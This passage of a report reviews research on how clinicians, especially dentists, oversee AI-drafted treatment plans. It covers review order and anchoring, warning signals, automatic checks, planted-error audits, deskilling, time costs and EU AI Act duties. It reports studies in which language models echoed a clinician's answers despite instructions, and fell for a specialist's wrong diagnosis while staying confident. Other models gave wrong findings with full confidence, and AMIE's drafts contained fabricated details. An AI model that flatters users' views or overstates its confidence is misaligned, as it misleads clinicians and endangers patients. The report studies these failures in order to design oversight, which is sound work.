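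About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The safety record reflects both the software and the physicians, since a physician could stop any bad renewal. The record is also short, and when no incidents occur in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 250 patients, that is 1.2%.

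Missing data are a weak point in the pilot. The software relies on pharmacy dispensing records, which don't include lab results, recent diagnoses or notes from hospital visits. The May memo acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it proposes only that Doctronic recommend that patients share their medical records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline. The office argues that a strict requirement would shut out patients without a regular doctor, and that the pilot's drug list already excludes the cases in which records matter most. Going ahead without the missing data is reasonable for a blood-pressure pill that a doctor has already prescribed and the patient can stop taking, but it would not be for an implant planned without a CBCT scan.

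Utah also has an agreement with Dentacor covering AI help in diagnosing certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. But no one seems to have tried staged autonomy for implant or aligner plans. A practice could try it by fully reviewing every plan at first, then limiting full reviews to plans that set off a trigger and a random sample of the rest. The dentist needs the sample to find out whether the triggers are missing faulty plans. The practice should keep separate records for lower molars and upper front teeth, go back to fully reviewing every plan after a software update, and always check the plan before drilling.

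A single dentist would see too few plans to show that serious faults are rare, though. A dentist who places 50 implants a year and finds no serious fault in the first year's plans can conclude only that the rate of such faults is probably below about 6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 60 years at that pace, so practices would have to pool their records or have the manufacturer do it.

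## Should the clinician decide before seeing the AI's plan?

A dentist who opens an AI-drafted implant plan usually sees the proposed position before deciding where they would put the implant themselves. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so the order of these steps may affect which errors a reviewer notices. The table compares four possible orders.

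| Order of work | Error it guards against | Work it adds for people |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan first, then the clinician's review | Slips and oversights in the clinician's own planning | The review |
| Clinician first, then the AI checks the result | The clinician anchoring on the AI's plan | A judgment or plan for every case |
| Both work independently, then someone compares the results | Either one anchoring on the other | A judgment or plan for every case, and sorting out the differences |
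| Clinician first, with the AI hidden unless it disagrees | The clinician following or dismissing advice because it comes from an AI | A judgment or plan for every case, and a second human opinion on some |

With ClinCheck Live Plan and the implant planners from Leuven, the AI produces a plan first and the dentist then reviews it. Of the orders considered here, only this one saves the dentist the work of planning.

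### AI as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Twenty-seven doctors saw its analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis and could revise their answers.

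Doctors scored 75% with their usual resources, 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they saw it second. The AI alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the paper's abstract seems to be the median), which wasn't significantly higher than the doctors who used it. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant either, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

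The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who then used the AI as a second opinion. Some of their improvement may come from looking at the case again, since no group took a second look without AI.

These results slightly favour showing the AI's analysis first, but this AI was usually right, so a doctor who stayed close to its answers would tend to score well. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

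Cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, about 9% longer than the 631 seconds when they saw the AI's answer first. This difference wasn't significant. Excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions raised the average for answering first to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first, and the difference became significant.

### When the AI follows the clinician

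Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But the doctors pasted in their answers along with the case, and the AI seems to have used them. The researchers compared 29 cases in which the AI had the doctor's answers with 29 in which it did not. In the first group, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. In the second, it included all three diagnoses from a doctor who had worked on the same case in only 3%. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, but the gap is large. A doctor who sees the AI agree may feel more certain, even though the AI has partly repeated the doctor's own answer.

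Telling an AI the clinician's diagnosis can make it less accurate if that diagnosis is wrong. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five language models on 200 diagnostic cases, half of them with images. The models were right 58.8% of the time, but accuracy fell to 35.5% when the prompt added that a specialist favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Their stated confidence still averaged 77%, and it was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

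The researchers always chose a plausible wrong diagnosis, and most of the images came from textbooks, so the drop could be smaller or larger in a dental practice. Still, the two studies give a good reason to withhold the dentist's opinion from a language model until it has answered. Telling the model to ignore the opinion did not work reliably in the doctors' trial. A planning agent that reads the dentist's notes might copy the dentist's opinion, but an implant planner that receives only the scans and the tooth number can't.

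### Does judging first protect against a wrong AI?

In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating in the last case contradicted the evidence. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and half judged it afterwards.

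In the case the AI rated incorrectly, 66% of those who judged first gave the correct rating, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's rating first. The first group then saw the AI's rating and could keep or change their own. Only 43% of them gave the correct final rating. The gap between 43% and 37% is small enough to be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's rating. Another 32 ended with the correct one, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Like the pathologists who moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, many people seem to have compromised between the evidence and the AI's rating.

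A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. About 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who saw the AI first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human judge first, using the AI for a second opinion, and having a third party settle disagreements.

These experiments apply only loosely to clinicians. The participants had no training in the task and no responsibility for the result, and the AI was wrong in a third of the cases. A dentist can also recheck the images. But some of the physicians who used CORA also abandoned a correct first answer.

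Specialists may also have the opposite problem of sticking to their first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's predictions with the X-ray, while others had to record provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

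The AI was more accurate than the radiologists in this study, so those who answered first lost some of the benefit of its advice. The order made little difference for findings that the researchers classed as critical or life-threatening, perhaps because specialists examine these carefully in either order. The study tested 19 radiologists on difficult X-rays of dogs, so it can't settle whether dentists should decide before seeing the AI's plan.

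If the dentist decides before seeing the AI's plan, the practice has a record of what the dentist thought without the AI. This doesn't ensure that the dentist will handle a disagreement with the AI well, and it leaves open who should resolve one.

### An AI that asks for another dentist

One answer is to bring in a second person and never show the AI's prediction to either that person or the clinician. *AI-initiated second opinions* tested this with records from 290 patients with deep tooth decay. Participants used an X-ray and a few clinical details to predict whether removing the decay would expose the pulp. The correct answers came from what happened when dentists treated the teeth, rather than from experts' opinions.

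Twenty-five dental students made 3,624 predictions. A hidden AI agreed with 2,539 of them, and those predictions were kept. In the other 1,085 cases (30%), another student's prediction replaced the first. This raised the students' average F1 score from 0.586 to 0.645. The paper also gives scores for two of the three experienced dentists who took part, 0.595 and 0.598.

The second student was no more skilled on average than the first. The method works because the AI picks out predictions that are more likely to be wrong. On the predictions it disputed, the students' F1 score was only 0.289, and replacing them with other students' predictions raised the score to 0.468. Asking two more students about every tooth and taking the majority view would have required far more extra opinions, 7,248 in total, and reached a score of only 0.608.

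However, the second opinions were simulated. The researchers collected all the predictions beforehand, then ran 1,000 simulations that drew a random classmate's answer whenever the AI disagreed with the first one. The students needed about 12 seconds per tooth, but a dentist in a practice would have to find a colleague, send the records and wait for a reply. A real colleague might also behave differently if they knew the AI had disagreed with the first answer.

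Hiding the AI's predictions also has a drawback, because students would have done better by following them every time than by asking a classmate. But in the earlier experiment, students who could see the predictions did little better than those who couldn't, so an AI that clinicians distrust may help more if its predictions stay hidden.

Even a perfect AI would have raised the score only to 0.729, because the second student could be wrong too. An imperfect AI also sometimes makes the same mistake as the first student, and because the two then agree, nothing prompts a second opinion. In implant planning, this would happen if the dentist and the software both marked the nerve canal too low.

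### AI as a check on the clinician's plan

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI that checks the clinician's work during real visits. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the AI. Clinical officers have less training than doctors and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

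An earlier study of nearly the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), confirms that the tool checks the clinician's own plan. The AI runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in certain fields, including those for the diagnosis and medication, and returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. It also checks the history and tests, so the clinician gets some feedback from it before forming a plan.

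Among 9,347 patients in the trial, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The AI may have prevented a few failures, but the trial can't show that it did.

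Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated treatment plans higher when the clinician had the AI. Clinicians could copy the AI's text into their notes, so some of this improvement may be in how they wrote the plans. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The clinicians often resisted good advice. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts judged their response unjustified in 72%. As with the veterinary radiologists, doing their own work first seems to have made many clinicians reluctant to change their minds.

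Korom and colleagues describe an early version of an AI check that ran only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to take them back. A dentist who uses AI to check a plan should probably run the check before showing the plan to the patient.

The Kenyan clinicians had to write a treatment plan anyway, so the AI could check it without adding much work. A dentist who already plans implants by hand could have software check the plans in the same way. This might make the plans safer, but it would not save planning time.

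### Does judging first use up the time saved?

The main objection to deciding first is that a dentist who makes a full plan before seeing the AI's has already done the work the software was supposed to do. In one Leuven study, planning took the expert 429 seconds and the software 150. At those speeds, planning by hand and then comparing the two plans would take longer than planning without AI.

Requiring a full independent plan gives the dentist an extra task, because a dentist who only reviews an AI plan doesn't have to position an implant at all. Answering first added only about a minute or a minute and a half in Everett's trial and no measurable time in the veterinary study, but those participants had to write their own answers in either order.

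The objection is therefore right about routine cases. Full independent plans still make sense for a few difficult cases, chosen by triggers like those in the previous section. If a practice planned a fifth of its cases by hand first, the added time would average about 86 seconds per case.

Judging first could also make some plans worse. Suppose it stops a dentist from accepting 30 in every 100 faulty plans, but leads them to spoil 1 in every 100 sound plans because they prefer their own idea. Judging first would then reduce total errors only if more than about 3% of the software's plans were faulty. It is more likely to help with decisions for which the software lacks information, or where a mistake would do serious harm.

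### A shorter commitment for the missing molar

A dentist could instead record a few decisions before opening the AI's plan. The procedure below is a proposal, and none of the studies above tested this approach with a complete treatment plan.

For the missing molar, the dentist would record three things:

- **Extract or keep.** The molar is already gone, so this concerns the teeth on either side. The dentist decides whether each can stay, needs treatment first or should come out. If the damaged molar were still in place, the dentist would also decide whether to save it.
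- **Implant or bridge.** The dentist records the choice, including a denture or no replacement if the patient prefers one of these, and a reason that comes from the patient.
- **No-go zones.** With the software's coloured outlines switched off, the dentist finds the nerve canal on the CBCT and marks how deep the implant may go.

Suppose the dentist measures 12 mm of bone above the canal and wants 2 mm of clearance, so the implant's tip can go no deeper than 10 mm. The software has drawn the canal 1 mm too low, so it measures 13 mm of bone, places the tip at 11 mm and reports 2 mm of clearance. Because 11 mm exceeds the dentist's limit, a fixed rule can block approval until the dentist has looked at the slices again.

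The software should not receive the depth limit until it has proposed a plan. If it had the 10 mm limit from the start, it would choose a shorter implant, and the dentist wouldn't learn that the nerve outline was wrong. Once the dentist has resolved the difference, the software can plan again with the correct limit.

The table checks the proposal against faults that could occur in the molar case.

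| Fault | Would the commitment reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The software draws the nerve canal too low | Yes, if the dentist measures correctly and the implant crosses the limit |
| Someone has left the software's nerve clearance at 1 mm | Yes, if the dentist uses 2 mm and the implant crosses the limit |
| The premolar has an untreated infection | Yes, if the dentist notices it when deciding whether to keep the tooth |
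| The patient would prefer a bridge | Yes, if the dentist asks |
| The CBCT predates the extraction | Probably not, because the dentist measures on the same old scan |
| The implant is badly placed under the crown | No |

The dentist would still need to review the finished plan for the last two faults, among others. The dentist's own measurement could also be wrong, as the physicists' measurements of prostate margins probably were. Allowing a difference of half a millimetre would reduce false alarms but also let some small errors through. Because clinicians can cling to their first answers, a dentist who finds a mismatch should recheck the image rather than automatically overrule the software.

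If committing to a plan before seeing the AI's took 60 seconds, it would use up about a fifth of the 279 seconds by which the software was faster than the expert. The 60 seconds is a guess, and someone would have to time this step in a practice. It could be shorter, because a dentist who has just examined the patient may already have made most of these decisions.

A proper test would randomise dentists to open the AI's plan immediately, make the short commitment first or draw up a full plan first. The researchers would plant errors in some of the AI plans and record how many each group caught, how many sound plans it made worse and how long it took. To detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, they would need about 80 reviews of faulty plans in each group, and more if each dentist reviewed several. The planted errors should include some that the commitment doesn't cover,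 such as a badly placed crown, because dentists who have just checked the nerve may look less carefully at everything else.

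## Which checks and displays reduce errors, and how much time do they take?

A safeguard takes time on every plan, including the sound ones, and the software saves only a few minutes per plan to begin with. The clinician's time balance for one plan is:

time saved = manual planning − preparation − review − (share of plans edited × editing time)

In the 2026 study by Elgarba and colleagues, planning an implant took the expert 429 seconds and the software 150. Nobody seems to have timed how long dentists take to review and edit the software's implant plans, so the figures for those steps in this example are invented. If review takes 120 seconds per plan, and the dentist edits 20% of plans for 300 seconds each, editing adds an average of 60 seconds per plan. The dentist then saves an average of 429 − 150 − 120 − 60 = 99 seconds per plan.

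The time saved depends heavily on how many plans need editing. With the same review time, the saving disappears once the dentist edits 53% of plans. Orthodontists changed 87% of Invisalign's first plans, and at that rate the dentist would lose 102 seconds per plan. The result also depends on the planning times. With the front-tooth study's medians of 420 and 246 seconds, a dentist who edited only 20% of plans would still take six seconds longer than by hand.

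The 150 seconds probably overstate the dentist's time, because they run from uploading the scans to exporting the plan and include some computing, during which the dentist can do something else. If the dentist were needed for only 30 of those seconds, the saving would rise from 99 to 219 seconds.

A practice that measures only time would rate a dentist who approves every plan without opening it as its most efficient reviewer, because that dentist saves the full 279 seconds.

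### How long did doctors take to review AI drafts?

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues measured review time in simulated primary care. They tested a restricted version of AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients by text. This version gives the patient no diagnosis or advice, but drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. A physician reviews and edits both drafts, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

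Ten physicians helped design the review screen. It shows the whole interview on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right, so the reviewer can compare the note with what the patient wrote. Every reviewer used this screen, so the study can't show whether the layout helped. A similar screen for implants would show the plain CBCT slices beside the plan.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario was run three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers worked under the same restrictions as AMIE, and the reviewers didn't know who had done each interview.

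Reviewing AMIE's drafts took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, a modest saving for a system that does the whole interview and writes it up. If reviewing and editing an implant plan also took 60% of the manual planning time, it would take 257 seconds. With another 150 seconds for preparation, the dentist would save only 22 seconds. The comparison is loose because interviewing a patient and planning an implant are very different tasks.

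The reviews also did little to improve the drafts. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after editing, and the edits improved them in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. This is one of the few direct measurements of how often reviewers make an AI's draft worse. The ratings may understate the value of the edits, because reviewers sometimes edited a note for billing or for the next doctor, and the raters may not have considered those purposes. Editing had a smaller effect on the treatment plans, which did not improve significantly either.

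The reviewers consistently corrected AMIE's fabricated or incorrect details. But the raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, and their usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

Reviewers accepted 93.3% of AMIE's messages, with or without edits. They accepted the same share of messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although raters thought AMIE's drafts were better. The reviewers found the work mentally demanding. AMIE's notes were much longer than the human-written ones, and many edits only shortened them. Dental planning software should probably keep its summary short and leave most of the screen for the images.

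The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, so the results might differ with a newer one.

### Do coloured warnings help?

A warning could help reviewers spend their time on the plans that need it. In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, posted a preprint on such a warning, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

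The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical test sets and, beside each recommendation, a percentage and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, the colour depended on confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. If the usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

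Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings helped only in the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points overall, so the warnings may have prevented about half of that loss. However, the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and may have differed in other ways. The physicians saw the reminder and the lights together, so it is unclear which helped.

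Some physicians may never have seen a warning, because it appeared only when they opened the recommendation. In the earlier trial, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If a similar share opened the recommendations here, the effect on those who saw the warnings was probably larger than 7.6 points.

Even so, the result is more promising than the one for image-based explanations, which made no significant difference in Jabbour's trial.

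### What if the warning is wrong?

Planted errors may make these warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so none of the three rating models had made them. In a clinic, the AI would make the error, and other models trained on similar material might make the same one and rate the recommendation highly.

Models can also report high confidence when they are wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test in which many models gave wrong findings with full confidence. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give a recommendation the same confidence score whether the patient was a textbook case or unlike any in its training. In implant planning, such an unusual patient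 might have a nerve canal that splits in two, and a green light could lead the dentist not to look for the second branch.

Let s be the share of faulty plans that the signal flags. Reviewers catch a share r of the faulty plans it flags and a share g of those it doesn't, and they would catch a share d with no signal at all. The signal helps when:

s × r + (1 − s) × g > d

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faulty plans without a signal, 80% of those with a red light and 20% of those with a green one. The signal then helps only if it shows red for more than two-thirds of faulty plans. If it showed red for only half of them, the share caught would fall from 60% to 50%. The main danger is that reviewers will miss faults in plans with a green light. A practice could avoid this by showing only red lights and leaving the other plans unmarked, although dentists might come to treat no light as a green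 one.

False warnings take up dentists' time. If 2% of plans are faulty, and a warning light turns red for 80% of those and 10% of sound plans, it would turn red for 114 of every 1,000 plans, and only 16 of those 114 would be faulty. If each red light added two minutes of review, the average would be about 14 seconds per plan. That delay is manageable, but about six out of seven red lights would be false alarms, and dentists could start to ignore them.

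A future trial should include cases in which the researchers deliberately show a green light beside a wrong recommendation.

### Does training help dentists use AI?

Dental students had gained little from seeing the pulp-exposure model's predictions. *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* reports a small trial of whether training would change that. Nine students in Copenhagen had an hour of one-to-one training on how the model works, how accurate it is and where it falls short. They also practised finding the thinnest layer between decay and pulp on 11 X-rays, and had to get at least eight right. Nine others watched a five-minute video. All 18 then judged 292 cases with the model's predictions on the screen.

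The trained students agreed with the AI in 83% of cases and the other students did in 76%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two groups' accuracy was almost the same, at 69% and 68%.

The paper suggests that the trained students avoided "blind trust". Its figures point the other way. Each case had only two possible answers, and the model was wrong in 22% of them, so the share of all cases in which students correctly overruled it is:

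correctly overruled = (accuracy − agreement + 0.22) / 2

This gives 7% of cases for the untrained students and 4% for the trained ones. The untrained students overruled about 32% of the wrong predictions, and the trained students 18%. The trained students also followed more of the correct predictions (83%, compared with 78%), which is why their accuracy didn't fall. The training seems to have made the students follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. With nine students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers estimate that a proper trial would need at least 31 per group.

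More trust in the AI would be useful if it were much better than the students, but a reviewer's job is to find its mistakes. Training for plan approval should therefore include faulty plans and show trainees which ones they missed. The hour of training in Copenhagen covered the model's weaknesses, but the practical exercise was about reading X-rays.

The trained students answered about two seconds faster per case. If that difference is real, a student would have to judge almost 2,000 teeth to save as much time as the hour spent on training.

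### What can automatic checks catch?

Automatic checks work best for errors that a person finds tedious to measure, such as the wrong margins in the prostate plans.

| Check | Can catch | Can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription against the clinic's standard | 66 Gy entered instead of 60 Gy | A wrong standard, or a patient who needs something else |
| Distance from the implant to the nerve canal | An edit that moves the implant too close | A nerve canal outlined in the wrong place |
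| Thickness of bone around the implant | An implant too close to the lip side | Bone that has shrunk since the scan |

None of these checks can show that the patient needs or wants the treatment. If someone has left the planner's minimum distance from the nerve at 1 mm, a check will catch this only if it uses a separately stored 2 mm limit.

A finished plan still needs checking even if the planner has a built-in limit. *Clinical Applicability of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Implant Planning and Surgical Guide Design* describes 2 mm of bone on the lip side as a rule-based constraint, but a quarter of the AI's plans left 1.4 mm or less. A separate check would have flagged those plans.

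Choosing the limit is harder, because the median thickness was 2.0 mm in both the AI's and the expert's plans. A rule that blocked everything under 2 mm could therefore have stopped up to half of each set, and dentists would soon learn to click past it. A practice could instead block only plans below a lower limit and show a warning for those between that limit and 2 mm. The practice would need to choose the lower limit on clinical grounds, because moving an implant to gain bone on one side may leave less on the other or spoil the crown's position.

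Dentists may also rely on the checks too much, as participants in the electronic prescribing experiment did when the system failed to give an alert. An "all checks passed" message encourages the same mistake. It would be better to list each measurement, the outline it came from and anything important the software did not check, such as the date of the scan.

The check itself should take very little time, so most of the added time comes from false alarms. If it flags 10% of plans and the dentist spends a minute on each flagged plan, that adds an average of six seconds per plan reviewed.

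Evidence that automatic checks help is limited. The arithmetic checks in the OpenGray study targeted conflicts that the researchers already knew about, and Court's group has not yet tested its margin warnings.

### Planted errors and audits in routine work

Even with good checks, a practice can't be sure its dentists still review the plans. It can find out by planting errors in their everyday work, a method that worked at the radiation oncologists' review meetings.

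The software company or a colleague would have to plant the errors, because a dentist would recognise their own. For example, the program could move an implant 1.5 mm towards the nerve, wait for the dentist to approve or reject the plan, then reveal the change and restore the original. It must never send the altered plan to the lab, even if the dentist approves it and immediately closes the program. Planted errors are therefore riskier in practice than in a simulation, where no patient could be treated from the faulty plan.

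Planting errors in plans to test whether dentists catch them takes little time. If the program alters 1 plan in 25 and the dentist spends two minutes reviewing the original afterwards, the check adds an average of about five seconds per plan. But a dentist who places 50 implants a year would see only two planted errors a year. Even after six years, the detection rate of a dentist who had caught 9 of 12 could only be estimated as somewhere between about 43% and 95%. Practices would have to pool their results to get a more precise estimate, and that would show how well dentists review plans in general but not which of them are careless.

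Audits can find faults that nobody planted as a test. A second dentist examines a random sample of approved plans, looking at the images and records first to avoid anchoring on the plan. An audit can also reveal a recurring fault that the first dentist may have stopped noticing, such as a bad setting in a template.

Small audit samples can give false reassurance. If 2% of approved plans have a serious fault, a sample of 50 has only a 64% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 150. Even if the sample includes a faulty plan, the second dentist may miss the fault. Auditing one plan in ten, at five minutes each, adds an average of 30 seconds per plan. A practice should audit plans before the lab makes the guide, because an audit after the operation can only help later patients.

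### Do clinicians lose the skill they need for review?

A dentist has to know how to find a nerve canal to notice that software has drawn it in the wrong place. A dentist who rarely finds the canal by hand may get worse at it. The best-known evidence of this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI for detecting polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference remained after adjusting for other factors.

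Critics offered other explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker of Brunel University pointed to major changes in the endoscopy department during the study.

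A change of habits would still matter to a patient whose doctor was working without AI, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that when a tool takes over one part of the work, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. They consider this safe only if doctors keep the skills they need for when the tool is unavailable or misleading. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

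A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

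| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither their results nor those of the experienced doctors differed significantly from before it was introduced, but the trial can't rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's adjusted estimate of 31% lower is outside that range, but that study counted adenomas rather than polyps of a certain size.

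The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it for some patients, so both studies' results could be right if the effect fades after doctors stop using AI. A dental practice is more like the Polish centres, because dentists would keep using the planner and occasionally have to recognise its mistakes.

Neither study tested whether practising without AI prevents a loss of skill, or whether a similar loss occurs in treatment planning. But planning one implant in ten by hand is a precaution that takes little time. Based on the first time balance, it adds 99 seconds for that implant, or about 10 seconds per case on average. It also gives the clinic an independent plan to compare with the software's.

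### What the safeguards cost together

Suppose a practice asks its dentists for a 60-second commitment before they open each AI plan, has them plan one case in ten by hand and audits one plan in ten for five minutes. The average time saved per case falls from 99 seconds to about five. If only 30 of the software's 150 seconds need the dentist's attention, it falls from 219 seconds to about 113. Whether a practice can use all of these safeguards and still save much time therefore depends largely on what the dentist does while the software is running, which is easy to time.

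If the practice doesn't have time for all the safeguards, it could run automatic checks on every plan and keep the slower safeguards for plans that set off a trigger and for a random sample. Times in the table that don't come from a study are estimates from the examples above.

| Safeguard | Error addressed | Best evidence | Time cost | Tested on treatment plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder and coloured signal | Accepting wrong advice | 7.6-point gain in a trial with 72 physicians | About 14 seconds per plan | No, on written diagnostic cases |
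| Training | Too little or too much trust | 18 dental students agreed with the AI more, with almost the same accuracy | One hour per person | No, on predictions of pulp exposure |
| Automatic checks | Values outside fixed limits | Caught nine of ten impossible requests in OpenGray | About 6 seconds per plan | On radiotherapy requests, not dental plans |
| Checklist | Forgetting to check something | Physicists caught 88% of errors with it and 68% without | Part of a review that usually took under 30 minutes | Yes, in simulated radiotherapy reviews |
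| Source beside the draft | Drafts that don't match the records | Vedadi and colleagues did not compare it with another screen | No separate estimate | On drafted plans for simulated patients |
| Short commitment before seeing the plan | Anchoring on the AI's plan | Indirect, from experiments on the order of judgments | About 60 seconds per plan | No |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who have stopped checking | Showed that 45% of errors went undetected at review meetings | About 5 seconds per plan | Yes, in routine radiotherapy meetings |
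| Audit of approved plans | Faults that review missed | No trial of its effect on AI-drafted dental plans | About 30 seconds per plan | Not on AI-drafted dental plans |
| Unaided practice | Loss of skill | Indirect, from colonoscopy studies with conflicting results | About 10 seconds per case | No |

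## What do laws and professional rules require of the clinician who approves?

Most of the rules described here require a qualified person to oversee the software or review its output, and that person is then responsible for the decision. None of the laws requires a practice to insert deliberate errors, audit its approvals or plan one implant in ten by hand. The most detailed rules are European, and they don't yet apply to software that plans implants.

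### The EU rule on automation bias

Some of the strictest duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. Most implant-planning software would probably qualify, because EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions.

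Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The maker must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The article requires the maker to make awareness possible, but not to show that reviewers catch errors. A conscientious maker could test whether dentists notice a misplaced canal. Another might only add a paragraph to the manual, and the article doesn't settle whether that would be enough. Awareness alone may not help much, since the physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI still followed wrong recommendations.

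The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) separately requires the clinic to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a practice with one dentist, that dentist will usually be responsible for both assigning the oversight and carrying it out.

### When do the EU duties start?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both duties. For AI in medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act planned.

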